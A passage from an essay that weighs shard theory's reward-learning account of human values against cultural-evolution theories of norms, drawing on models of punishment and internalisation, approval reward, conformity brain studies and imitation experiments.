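Something else has to sustain norms that require large sacrifices. In Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model, enough punishment can stabilise any norm. For example, if digging a well takes each villager five hours and everyone may drink from it, the people who dig are always five hours worse off than the people who don't, however good the water is. A penalty worse than losing five hours removes the advantage of staying at home. The same penalty would also make people spend five hours on a ritual that helped nobody, because whether punishment can sustain a norm depends only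 on how much people lose by following it, not on what the group gains.

Punishing shirkers is a burden too, and a villager might prefer to dig and leave the punishing to others. Chudek and Henrich describe how even weak conformity can solve this problem. When nearly everyone punishes shirkers, people rarely have to punish someone for failing to do so. Being willing to punish non-punishers therefore takes almost no effort, and a weak tendency to follow the majority can sustain that willingness. This keeps people punishing shirkers, which keeps people digging. Other models rely on reputation, with neighbours refusing to help anyone who has broken a norm.

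The theory can therefore explain why people hold values that do them no good. Chudek and Henrich mention societies that reshaped infants' skulls, and others whose members spread disease by eating their dead relatives. They use *cultural group selection* to explain why so many norms are nevertheless useful. Groups with more cooperative norms may win wars, raise more children, attract migrants or inspire imitation, which spreads their norms. Henrich and Muthukrishna say this process could be stronger for culture than for genes, because migrants' children tend to adopt the norms of the place where they grow up.

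These models show what could sustain a norm, but they don't establish which mechanisms actually do. Chudek and Henrich write that how real societies, particularly small-scale ones, sustain their norms is one of the questions that still need research.

### How a norm becomes an end in itself

Punishment could make the girl refuse beef at home, but it wouldn't explain why she refuses it at her friend's house. The theorists explain this by the effect of norms on human evolution. Once people lived in groups that enforced norms, those who quickly learned and followed the local rules would have avoided penalties and gained allies. Natural selection would then have favoured genes that made this easier. Chudek and Henrich call the result *norm-psychology*, the evolved capacities for working out, remembering, following and enforcing a community's standards, and for making amends after breaking them.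 It includes feelings such as shame, guilt and pride, as well as the internalisation of norms.

Selection could favour internalising norms because people are bad at judging when following a norm benefits them. If they judged this perfectly, those who followed norms only when it benefited them should do at least as well. Suppose a woman can gain 6 by cheating today but will lose 10 next year when her neighbours stop helping her. If she values anything a year away at half its worth, the loss feels like 5, so she cheats and ends up 4 worse off. Her sister, who hates cheating, keeps her neighbours' help. Henrich and Muthukrishna mention this advantage and add that internalised norms may save mental effort.

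Chudek and Henrich also cite brain-imaging studies in which cooperating and punishing in line with local norms activated reward circuits, much as a cash payment does. This result fits shard theory, but it doesn't show whether people came to care about the norms because following them was rewarding, or found it rewarding because they already cared. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite behavioural evidence that people become more likely to follow norms when they have little time to weigh costs and benefits, though they acknowledge that selection bias could explain this.

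*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) tests whether the capacity to internalise norms could evolve in a population that began with no concern for them. In its computer simulations, individuals choose whether to join a collective action and whether to punish free riders, who benefit without contributing. According to a press release from NIMBioS, the research institute where Gavrilets works, groups in the model act together either against nature, for example by hunting or defending themselves against predators, or against rival groups.

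Each individual tries to maximise a utility, a score that combines material payoff with the value of following norms. Norms have no weight at first, but may gain some as the ability to internalise them evolves. A simple utility of this kind is:

u = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × value of following the norm

Here η is a person's ability to internalise norms, from 0 to 1. Suppose that joining a hunt leaves someone 1 unit worse off than staying at home, and that the norm gives joining a value of 3. If η is 0.1, joining scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, so the person stays at home. If η is 0.5, joining scores +1, so the person joins. Anyone with η above 0.25 will join. If people who stay at home can expect penalties worth 0.8, joining leaves them only 0.2 worse off than staying, and anyone with η above about 0.06 will join.

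In the closely related model of *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, the ability to internalise norms evolves because individuals with higher material payoffs reproduce more. High utility doesn't itself help genes to spread, so someone who hunts gladly while others stay at home may be satisfied and still leave fewer children.

Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone was ineffective. A likely reason is that people who contribute without punishing help free riders, but punishment makes free riding less advantageous. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa extended the simulation, using groups of 16, and also found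 that norms that prioritised punishment over cooperation encouraged internalisation.

Most simulated individuals internalised norms to an intermediate degree. In some cases, a few "oversocialized" individuals would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of the harm to themselves, and a few "undersocialized" ones ignored norms completely. The model therefore predicts that people in one society will differ in how far they internalise the same norm. For example, two sisters may both avoid beef at home, but only one may mind eating it elsewhere.

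The model explains why a capacity for internalisation might evolve, but *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that the result assumes people can already learn social norms by reinforcement. A rival to shard theory would need to explain that ability, so a shard theorist could accept the whole evolutionary story.

Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, went further and modelled how one person's attitude changes. *Modelling social norms*, a review of such models, gives the equation:

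y′ = y + α(x − y) + β(X − y) + γ(G − y)

Here y is how strongly the girl believes she should avoid beef, x is how much she avoids it in practice, X is how much her peers avoid it, and G is what an authority such as a priest recommends. At each step, her attitude y moves a little towards x, X and G. If y = 0, x = 0.5, X = 1 and G = 1, with α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, then y rises to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35 in one step.

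None of these terms is a reward. Material payoffs affect her attitude only indirectly, by influencing what she and her peers do. If the equation describes people fairly well, they can acquire a conviction in a way that doesn't obviously involve reward. But Gavrilets assumes these influences and doesn't derive them from the brain, so a shard theorist could reply that β is large only because agreeing with one's peers is rewarding. Research on norms can't yet settle the matter. *How we learn social norms* proposes three ways a person might internalise a new norm, including as a personal value and as a default option, but says it "remains unclear" how people store and represent one.

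### Is the machinery for learning norms inborn?

Cultural-evolution theorists disagree about where norm-psychology comes from. Henrich and others think that genes build mechanisms specialised for norms, as Sripada and Stich also proposed. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, agrees that people learn the content of norms from others, but argues that they also learn much of their ability to think about norms in this way.

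Heyes thinks the usual evidence for inborn machinery for norms is weaker than it looks. Societies with similar problems and the same general ability to learn could have invented norms independently, so finding norms in every society doesn't show that the machinery is inborn. The importance of norms doesn't show it either, because reading is also important and is too recent for genes to have built a mechanism for it. By age 3, children have heard years of casual remarks about how people should behave, which could explain why they object when a puppet performs an action differently from an adult. To show that the machinery is inborn, nativists would have to show that it appears before children have had enough experience to learn it, and Heyes says they haven't tried.

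Heyes also has evidence against a specialised mechanism for learning what is required. Such a mechanism should distinguish what is required from what is merely common, yet people routinely confuse the two. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". This is decent evidence but not decisive, because what most people do is a good clue to what they require, and a specialised mechanism might well use it. Heyes anticipates this reply and says nativists would need to specify when such confusion was useful to our ancestors.

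The brain evidence is less conclusive. Heyes cites a study in which learning a group's preferences relied on the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earns points. This finding fits her view, but it would also fit a specialised mechanism that identifies norms and then passes the results to a general reward system.

On Heyes's account, genes provide a modest starter kit. It includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices, greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have, and better general learning and memory. With these, a young child learns to follow norms in much the same way she learns to reach for toys. Later, through conversation and correction, she develops what Heyes calls a *cognitive gadget*, a specialised way of thinking that culture builds during childhood, as it builds the ability to read. The girl doesn't need this gadget to push away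 her beef at four, because she is reacting to how earlier dinners went. She does need it at nine to say that her family doesn't eat beef and argue about whether gravy counts.

Heyes's account is closer to shard theory's picture of the brain than Henrich's is. Heyes and the shard theorists both start with fairly crude inborn rewards and general learning, and neither needs an inborn concept of a norm. They also agree about prestige, because Heyes doesn't rely on the inborn status detector that Turner rules out. She thinks young children may copy high-status people simply because these people are more noticeable, for example because they are louder or others are looking at them. Sripada and Stich's mechanism is harder to reconcile with Turner's argument, since an inborn ability to recognise norm-governed behaviour seems to require the kind of access to abstract concepts that he thinks genes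 lack.

Like Pope, Heyes uses conditioned reinforcement to explain how following a norm could become enjoyable for its own sake. Her example is a Victorian child who gets smiles for standing up whenever an adult enters the room, until she enjoys the act of standing itself. (The problem of fading applies here too.)

Heyes's account resembles shard theory but differs from it in two ways. Heyes thinks that much early enforcement of norms depends on familiarity, because people and other animals come to like things they have encountered often, even without reward. A child used to beef-free meals might feel uneasy at the sight of a hamburger even if nobody has ever rewarded her for avoiding one. Shard theorists would need to add this effect to their account. They also have no counterpart to Heyes's gadget, which implies that culture produces some of the processes people use to reason about values,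 as well as the values themselves.

### How much of what people value comes from culture?

Henrich and Muthukrishna say that people acquire "a substantial portion of our phenotype" from culture. A phenotype is all of a person's observable traits, not just their values. Neither they nor Chudek and Henrich give a percentage, so the claim that most human values come from culture is stronger than what they write.

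Cultural-evolution theorists claim that people learn from others which acts their community requires and forbids, and often learn to want what those others want. This leaves room for inborn preferences. Heyes observes that researchers in Henrich's tradition tend to leave open whether some norm content is innate, and Chudek and Henrich describe norms as building on older instincts for kinship and reciprocity. They accept that people everywhere favour close relatives. Culture extends this preference to some distant relatives but not to others, so a man may care about certain cousins as if they were brothers because of where he grew up.

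The share of human values that comes from culture is hard to quantify because it depends on how we count values. If every food taboo, greeting and rule of dress is a separate value, culture almost automatically supplies the great majority. If we weight values by how much people would give up for them, avoiding pain and protecting one's children count for much more, and culture's share could be much smaller.

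## Can social approval turn a society's norms into personal values?

One way to combine the two theories is to say that culture supplies the norms and other people's approval supplies the reward. Shard theorists have hinted at this, remarking that a person may develop a "social shard" because fitting in led to reward in the past. When a reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy, a shard theorist admitted not knowing, but guessed that culture or imitation might first introduce the reaction, which reward could then strengthen.

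These hints don't explain why another person's opinion is rewarding at all, or how that reward could produce a value that lasts when nobody is there to approve.

### An inborn reward for being liked

Steven Byrnes, whose essays about the brain influenced shard theory, offered an answer to both questions in 2025. He proposed that people have an inborn *approval reward*, which they get when their friends, or people they admire, seem to feel good about them or what they are doing. If those people seem to feel bad about them, the effect is a punishment instead.

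The effect of approval depends heavily on who gives it. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and to ignore, or even openly defy, 40-year-olds. Cultural-evolution theorists would explain this by a bias towards learning from prestigious people of a similar age. Byrnes explains much of the same pattern by suggesting that approval is more rewarding when it comes from someone the learner looks up to. He thinks that most rebels also follow norms, but have learned them from different people, perhaps characters in a film.

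Byrnes attributes the reward to a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the same circuit makes people enjoy a friend's happiness and an enemy's misery. The circuit's response depends on whether the brain currently classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on bodily arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important. Eye contact raises arousal, which may be why embarrassed people look away.

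Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts is a problem for this circuit, because a girl's concept of her grandmother approving of her is learned. But she uses the same concept of happiness for "I am happy" and "she is happy", and Byrnes thinks this overlap lets the inborn circuit respond to what she believes her grandmother feels. This resembles Pope's explanation of the salt-deprived rats, in which genes reach a learned concept through something they can already detect.

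Byrnes acknowledges that the anatomy is speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has discovered the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He models them on hunger, where some neurons are active when an animal is hungry, others are active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. He also says there could just as well have been several social circuits instead of one. Approval could still be rewarding if he is wrong about the circuit, but shard theorists would then need another explanation of how genes produce the reward.

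### Approval in an empty room

Because the proposed circuit responds to thoughts about other people's feelings, imagining their approval can also trigger it. Imagined approval has a much weaker effect than a real smile, but people can imagine it at any moment. Byrnes guesses that a typical person might do so 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He calls the resulting feeling pride. When someone he respects compliments one of his posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and he suspects he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he reads.

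The girl who refuses a hamburger at her friend's house could be doing something similar. She may feel bad when she pictures her grandmother's face, even if she knows her grandmother will never find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear. He is confident of the effect only in the short term, and he expects some people to break norms when they are sure they will get away with it.

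Approval reward may also explain why people regard some of their wants as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will probably say that he wants to walk but is addicted to his book. If they admire readers instead, he will probably say that he wants to read but is too restless. Byrnes thinks this happens because people imagine how they look to others when they think about themselves. If the man's friends admire walking, the thought "I am someone who walks" feels good, so he comes to want to want to walk. He will then use willpower to walk, and he might take a pill that made him like it more.

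It is less clear what the girl values. She could care about avoiding beef itself, or avoid it only as a means to being admired. Byrnes considers a similar case, in which someone brings good news to a friend called Zoe. He thinks the messenger is pleased simply because Zoe will be happy, while on another theory the messenger is pleased because Zoe will like him more afterwards. Byrnes calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict nearly the same behaviour, but it matters for whether a norm has become a personal value. According to shard theory, credit assignment strengthens whatever the child was thinking when the reward arrived. If she was thinking "this is beef, so move the plate", she may come to care about the beef. If she was thinking "Granny will be proud of me", she may come to care about pride, and would then eat beef among people who admired her for it.

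One reader of Byrnes's post described a strong need to be liked but almost no guilt or sense of taboo. That combination would be rare if approval reliably turned norms into values. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without recognising it, and the reader only partly agreed. A single self-report can't refute a theory, but it suggests that a person may want approval without internalising norms.

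### Two children with the same reward rule

The proposal is easiest to see with two girls who have identical reward circuitry. Both learn from the rule

r = taste + approval

and both find beef and pork equally tasty, at +1 each. The first girl's village forbids beef and eats pork. The second girl's village forbids pork and eats beef. In either village, eating the permitted food earns approval of +1, and eating the forbidden food earns −3.

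V in the learning equation from the juice example, V ← V + α(r − V), now stands for how attractive a food has become to the girl. With the baby's learning rate of 0.2, ten tastes of a food bring V to about 0.89 of the food's reward, r.

| | Taste | Approval | Reward, r | V after ten tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First girl, beef | +1 | −3 | −2 | −1.79 |
| First girl, pork | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.79 |
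| Second girl, beef | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.79 |
| Second girl, pork | +1 | −3 | −2 | −1.79 |

The girls end up with opposite food values. Each girl learned her dislike through reward, but her village determined which food she came to dislike. The disapproval has to be strong enough to outweigh the taste. If the disapproval were only −0.5, eating beef would still bring the first girl a reward of +0.5, and she would go on liking it, though less than pork.

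Suppose the first girl moves away and eats beef where nobody minds. Her reward is +1 each time, and after five hamburgers V has risen from −1.79 to about +0.09, so her dislike has gone. But if she still imagines her grandmother's disapproval, and this adds −1.5 to her reward, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 each time. V then rises towards −0.5 and never becomes positive.

She may also keep her dislike simply because, as long as she avoids beef, she never learns that eating it no longer gets her into trouble. Scolding a child for eating something could therefore have a more lasting effect than smiling at her for refusing it, because each time she refuses, she can see whether people still smile.

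Neither village in this example has the better diet. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, argue that rewarding or punishing people for how well they follow norms readily creates and preserves arbitrary differences like this one. If people copied whatever worked best, lasting differences between groups would have to reflect differences in their environments. Their argument supports the idea that social reinforcement can keep the two villages' norms different, though it doesn't show that the villagers adopt those norms as personal values.

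### The case from the cultural side

Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, makes a similar proposal, starting from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book. Boyd and Richerson treated reinforcement as a form of individual learning, and so as an alternative that takes more effort than learning from others. Cadenas thinks they dismissed reinforcement too quickly, because it takes little effort when other people supply it.

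People can learn more safely and quickly from others' disapproval than from experience. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, but being scolded for picking it only upsets her. Experience is also hard to interpret. If a farmer's crop fails, the cause could be his technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, and he has lost a year finding out that something went wrong. An experienced neighbour who sees a mistake can show disapproval while the farmer is still planting.

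This argument shows that approval can beat trial and error, but not that it beats copying. The forager gains 8 units of food by copying a neighbour and 6 by testing plants herself. If the neighbour instead scolds her when she picks the wrong plant, and the scolding sets her back by half a unit, she gains 7.5, which is still less than she would gain by copying. Approval must therefore offer something that copying doesn't. An example in a footnote suggests that this may be motivation, since showing a child what to do doesn't always make her want to do it. Cadenas describes a farmer's child who has to plant corn kernels at set distances across a whole field. The child soon gets distracted, drops kernels and takes shortcuts, so an adult has to stay nearby and disapprove.

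Byrnes thinks people are born finding approval rewarding, while Cadenas describes how children could learn to. A happy parent tends to bring food, warmth and kind touches, while an angry one tends to bring loud noises. For a baby who learns these connections, a parent's good mood becomes a conditioned reinforcer. *Teaching and the origin of the normativity* (Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro, 2024) gives genes a larger role and proposes that humans have an innate understanding of norms.

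The learned version requires less from genes, but it again has the problem that enjoyment of approval should fade once approval stops leading to food or warmth. Adults still enjoy the approval of a stranger on the internet, which rarely leads to either. An inborn reward wouldn't fade in this way. Children whose carers' moods had little to do with how they were treated could provide a test, since they should grow up caring less about approval if the learned version is right.

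Cadenas also aims for less than Byrnes. Cadenas defines a norm as only a standard or rule that describes a regularity in behaviour, and treats internalisation as a further question. The paper's main example is divination. The Kantu people of Kalimantan, in Borneo, use omens from birds to choose where to plant. Henrich has suggested that this helps them by randomising their choices, since farmers who trust their own judgement wrongly assume that a recently flooded site won't flood again. Cadenas adds that people who consult the omens earn their neighbours' approval, while people who look for alternatives risk disapproval. This could keep the practice going for generations even if some farmers privately thought it was nonsense. Cadenas's account explains how approval spreads a norm, but it needs something like Byrnes's imagined approval to explain how the norm becomes a farmer's own value.

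### Does disagreement register as an error in the brain?

If other people's approval is a reward, the brain should respond to losing it much as it responds to losing money. The term r − V in the learning equation is the *prediction error*, the reward a learner gets minus the reward she expected. In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity* (2009), Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues looked for a similar signal when people disagreed with a group.

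Participants in a brain scanner rated how attractive women's faces were. After each rating, they saw the supposed average of other people's ratings. When they rated the faces again later, their ratings had moved towards the group's. Disagreement with the group had increased activity in the rostral cingulate zone, an area involved in processing conflict, and reduced it in part of the ventral striatum, an area associated with expecting reward. Klucharev and colleagues noted that this pattern resembled a prediction error. The size of this response also predicted whether people would change their ratings.

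*The neuroscience of social conformity*, a 2015 review, reports that other groups have found comparable signals. One study it cites, *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn et al., 2010), used music instead of faces. Brain scans of 28 adults showed that agreeing with two expert reviewers about a piece of music activated part of the ventral striatum, which also responded when participants received a token for music they wanted.

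The meaning of the signal is less clear. A woman who learns that everyone else finds a face attractive might fear disapproval, or she might conclude that she misjudged it. Psychologists call these normative and informational conformity. *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, which continues Klucharev's line of research, suggests that both involve prediction errors, and that similar brain mechanisms operate when people try to stay consistent with their own earlier attitudes. A signal that appears in all these situations shows that the brain detected a mismatch, but not that the person found it painful.

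A more direct test is whether agreement makes other things more likeable, as a reward should. *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, from 2019, treated agreement with a group as a learned reward, and agreeing with a few experts might be more rewarding than agreeing with a crowd of laypeople. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested the idea in two experiments with 359 people, who gambled online in groups of three. Each player chose between two abstract shapes, then saw what both shapes paid and what the others had chosen. The shapes also turned a particular colour for each combination of result and agreement, such as winning when everyone had made the same choice.

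Winning money made players like the accompanying colours more, but agreeing with the other players had no detectable effect on how much they liked the colours. Players still conformed. In the first experiment, they were more likely to stick with a shape that had just lost if both other players had also chosen it. A model in which players copied one another fitted their choices better than one in which agreement was rewarding.

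These results count against the idea that all conformity works through reward, but they don't refute approval reward. Money had only a small effect on the colour ratings in the first experiment, so the effect of a weaker social reward might have gone undetected. More importantly, the game didn't involve approval. Byrnes ties the reward to the feelings of friends and people we admire, and a stranger who picks the same shape hasn't expressed any feelings about us. The 2009 study has the same limitation, since participants saw average ratings from people who knew nothing about them. To test approval reward, experimenters would need to pair the colours with a friend's pleasure or disappointment at what the player had just done.

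### How could anyone start enforcing a norm?

A reader objected to Byrnes that approval better explains why people keep enforcing a norm than why they start. If people admire honesty, being honest will win their approval. Punishing a liar will win it too, but only if onlookers already know that people punish what they dislike. In a society where nobody had ever punished a liar, onlookers wouldn't take punishment as a sign of honesty, so approval would give nobody a reason to start. Sympathy for victims might lead people to punish harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

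Byrnes replied with a two-step story in which enforcement begins with ordinary quarrels that don't involve norms. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's push for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth less as a friend and more as an enemy. Alice gets angry and wants to retaliate. Anyone who sees enough of these quarrels will learn that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

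Once everyone knows this, anger can win approval. Suppose that Carol admires Doris, and Doris cares about honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty too, and Carol will enjoy Doris's approval. The same would happen if Doris cared about baggy jeans, so the explanation also applies to anger at harmless offences.

The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how the brain reclassifies a friend as an enemy, which he admits he hasn't worked out in detail. His reply therefore shows that enforcement could begin without existing norms, but it relies on another mechanism that is conjectural.

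Cadenas solves the same problem with an idea from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that human ancestors were cooperating by about 1.8 million years ago. When a group hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat, and the others are angry because they get less, even if there is no norm against it. Parents then have a good reason to disapprove of greed in their children before armed hunters do, and the children have a good reason to take notice, since their parents want them to do well. This is a convincing origin for a norm of fair sharing, where people are protecting their own food, but it is less convincing for a ban on beef, which needs something like Carol's wish to impress Doris.

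### Which theory gains more?

Social approval gives shard theory a way to explain norms, which Pope and Turner's example of a baby and her juice doesn't provide. But shard theorists may then have to accept an inborn social circuit considerably more sophisticated than a detector for sugar or smiles. They would also have to explain when a child comes to value the norm instead of the approval.

Learning from social approval would help cultural-evolution theorists explain why people care about norms they didn't invent. It might also weaken the case for an evolved system dedicated to norms, if approval and general learning are enough. Heyes would welcome that, but Sripada and Stich would not. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews list reinforcement learning as one of several rival explanations, alongside prediction error, shared intentions and specialised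 adaptations. People may also take on some values through imitation or language, without any reward.

The proposal also makes a person's values depend more on the people around her than the juice example suggests. In a discussion of shard theory, a critic argued that people behave well because they live among others whose feedback they can't ignore. A defender replied that this feedback matters because of the reinforcement it causes inside the brain. But on Byrnes's account, people can avoid much of that reinforcement. Someone whose friends disapprove of her interests may stop mentioning them, find new friends, or decide that the old ones don't matter. Powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers. If approval builds values, the people who give it have to stay in a person's life, or at least in her imagination.

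The evidence supports the proposal's claim about culture better than its claim about reward. The two girls dislike different foods because they grew up in different villages, whatever happens in their brains. The claim that approval taught them these dislikes rests on a circuit that nobody has found and on brain scans that may show only that people notice when they disagree.

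## Do people take on values by imitation, without reward?

Approval reward is one explanation for the girl's reluctance to eat beef. A cultural-evolution theorist could offer a simpler one: she saw her grandmother refuse beef and came to feel the same way. If people can acquire values by copying others, without any reward, then reward learning is only part of how values form.

### The exploration argument

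One argument for imitation is that reward can only strengthen what a learner has already tried or thought of. The same limit keeps the juice-loving baby from wanting reward itself. Machine-learning researchers call trying new actions *exploration*. Young children often push away food, so a child might well push away a piece of beef by chance. She is much less likely to fast from dawn to dusk on one particular day of the year unless she has seen her parents do it.

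Chance is even less help with long procedures. Suppose that preparing a poisonous root takes eight steps, and that a cook could do each step in four ways. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 possible recipes, and trying them all at one a day would take about 180 years. By watching her grandmother, the cook can learn a working recipe in an afternoon.

This is a good argument that people need others to show them what to do, but a weaker one about how they come to care about doing it. A shard theorist can say that copying gets the child to fast once, and that praise and a feast at sunset then reinforce the fasting. On this view reward can also strengthen thoughts, so it could work even if she only imagined fasting after seeing her mother do it. Imitation would then be a kind of exploration. The argument counts against the reward account only if watching someone can change what a person values as well as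 what she tries.

### Does watching change what people value?

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tested something close to this. In their first two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, people repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. The better symbol won a point 70 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. Between their own turns, participants saw which symbol another player chose, but never whether it won. They thought they were watching a fellow participant, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time, and an unskilled one picked it 20 per cent.

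Najar and colleagues compared three models of copying. In the first, decision biasing, seeing a choice makes the learner more likely to try the same symbol on her next turn but doesn't affect her values. This is imitation as exploration. In model-based imitation, she works out what the demonstrator prefers and takes that into account. In value shaping, the demonstrator's choice directly raises the value that she herself gives the symbol:

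V ← V + αᵢ(1 − V)

This is the learning equation from the juice example with r = 1, where αᵢ is the learning rate for copying. The learner's value changes as if she had chosen the symbol herself and won, so Najar and colleagues call the other player's choice a pseudo-reward. If αᵢ is 0.1 and V starts at 0, watching the other player choose the symbol three times raises V to about 0.27 without the learner winning anything.

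When the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping fitted best for an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and all of them in the second. Decision biasing predicts that people copy a demonstration less on their second turn after seeing it than on their first, and it couldn't reproduce how long the influence lasted. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model with no copying did best. A model in which people copy more from someone who agrees with them fitted better still, which suggests that participants judged the demonstrators by their own experience.

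The result held up in data from 302 people who played a different version of the game, though value shaping best explained the behavior of only about half of them. Only the players who also saw the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test, half of the total, copied the better demonstrator more than the worse one. This fits the cultural-evolution theorists' claim that people use signs of ability to decide whom to learn from. In all three experiments, participants learned more from their own wins and losses than from other people's choices.

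These findings suggest that imitation does more than give people something to try. They also fit the gambling experiments of Mauter and Liljeholm, in which people copied one another without seeming to enjoy agreement. Seeing someone choose a symbol could have raised its value for the observer.

But the participants may not have come to value the symbols for their own sake. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that they knew the symbols could win, so they may have taken a demonstrator's choice as evidence about which symbol was more likely to win. Participants also had to select the demonstrator's symbol themselves before the game would continue, so a reward theorist could say that they did perform the action and that getting it right was a small success.

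### Ends and means

Rigoli's objection depends on the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it brings. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) bases a framework for how culture shapes values on this difference. If a child opens the fridge to get chocolate, the fridge is a means and the chocolate is an end. In this framework, only ends have value, and a "reward" is a desired outcome such as the chocolate, not the signal inside the learner.

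Much social learning is about how to get things people already want. A woman who copies a prestigious person's haircut may have come to like the haircut itself, or she may just want some of the prestige. Rigoli and Lennon say it is unknown when prestige changes what people like, as in the first case. The same doubt applies to the experiments that cultural-evolution theorists cite as evidence that people copy preferences.

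Rigoli and Lennon describe three ways something neutral could become an end, using medieval French serfs as their example. A serf whose lord punishes him for disobedience may come to value obedience itself. This is *direct conditioned reinforcement*, because he experienced the punishment. If he sees the lord punish a neighbour, or hears a tale about it, the learning is *vicarious conditioned reinforcement*. But he might also come to value obedience just because the people around him obey. This is *imitative incentive learning*, in which he infers what other people are pursuing and starts to pursue it himself. Shard theory can accommodate direct conditioning easily, and vicarious conditioning with some work, but imitative incentive learning would be a real addition to it.

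Experimenters can show that something has become an end in itself by making what it used to lead to unappealing. Rigoli describes an experiment in which J. A. Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water. They then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. When the rats could later press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, they pressed it repeatedly. Since the sugar was no longer worth having, the cue must have become attractive in itself.

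This supports shard theory because it shows that reward can create an end that no longer depends on wanting the original reward. It doesn't fully solve the problem of fading, though. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcers may fade in only one setting, since other conditioned responses often return when an animal moves to a new place. Nobody has established this for conditioned reinforcers. It is also unclear how conditioning could produce an abstract end. Rigoli guesses that someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might infer that she values respecting tradition.

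Imitation offers another solution to fading. Suppose nobody smiles any more when the girl refuses beef, so each dinner cuts her reluctance, V, to 0.8 of its previous level. At each dinner she also sees two relatives refuse beef, and each refusal raises V by the value-shaping equation with αᵢ = 0.1. The combined effect of one dinner is:

V ← 1 − 0.9²(1 − 0.8V) = 0.19 + 0.648V

V then settles at about 0.54 instead of falling to 0. Her relatives don't have to approve of what she does, as long as she keeps seeing them refuse. If she moves away, her reluctance should fade, so this doesn't explain why some people keep a taboo for decades while living among strangers.

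Rigoli and Lennon make a similar argument about whole societies. When conditions change, new rewards and punishments lead some people to adopt new values, while others keep the old ones because they imitate the majority. They suggest that at the start of the Industrial Revolution a few English textile employers came to value innovation, while most kept the older values of the guilds. This reading of history is speculative, but it would explain how a taboo can persist after the conditions that first made it rewarding are gone.

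### Evidence from children

Children can learn from rewards they only see other people receive. In a 1976 experiment that Rigoli discusses, S. J. Arenson divided 36 preschoolers into three groups. One group put a stylus into a hole and saw a green light along with a reward. Another group watched other children do this, and a control group did neither. All the children then chose between two holes, only one of which turned on the light. Those who had watched chose the light more often than either the control group or the children who had received the rewards themselves. But the experiment didn't include anything like the lithium chloride, so the children may have wanted the light because they thought a reward would follow.

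Rats may be capable of something similar, although Rigoli and Lennon say there is no evidence of vicarious conditioned reinforcement in other species. A rat normally learns little about a new cue if it can already predict its food without it. In *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, rats did learn about a new cue when it meant that a partner would get a pellet too. The effect survived a control for the sound of the extra pellet, but disappeared when the partner was absent. (Learning about a cue isn't the same as working to obtain it, so Rigoli and Lennon could still be right.)

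It is harder to show that people adopt an end when they don't see anyone get a reward. Rigoli cites a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura in which children watched an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded the adult, and the children had no obvious social reward for copying, yet they were later more aggressive towards a doll than children who hadn't seen the attack. Rigoli suggests that they had adopted the adult's goal of damaging the doll. A simpler explanation, again based on exploration, is that hitting a doll is fun and the adult had shown the children that they could do it.

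Adults' preferences also shift towards other people's. In one experiment, participants chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, first for themselves and then for a partner whose preferences they learned through feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. But Rigoli notes that the feedback may have felt like approval or disapproval of their choices, which would make the shift a case of reward learning.

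In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) studied six children aged 3 to 5. At first, getting a small plastic disc (or, for one child, a piece of string) for a correct answer didn't encourage the children to perform well. The children then watched their peers receive discs, though according to Rigoli they couldn't see what the peers were doing to earn them. After that, the discs improved the children's performance. Rigoli considers this study and similar ones the most compelling evidence for imitative incentive learning, because the discs had never led to anything else the children wanted.

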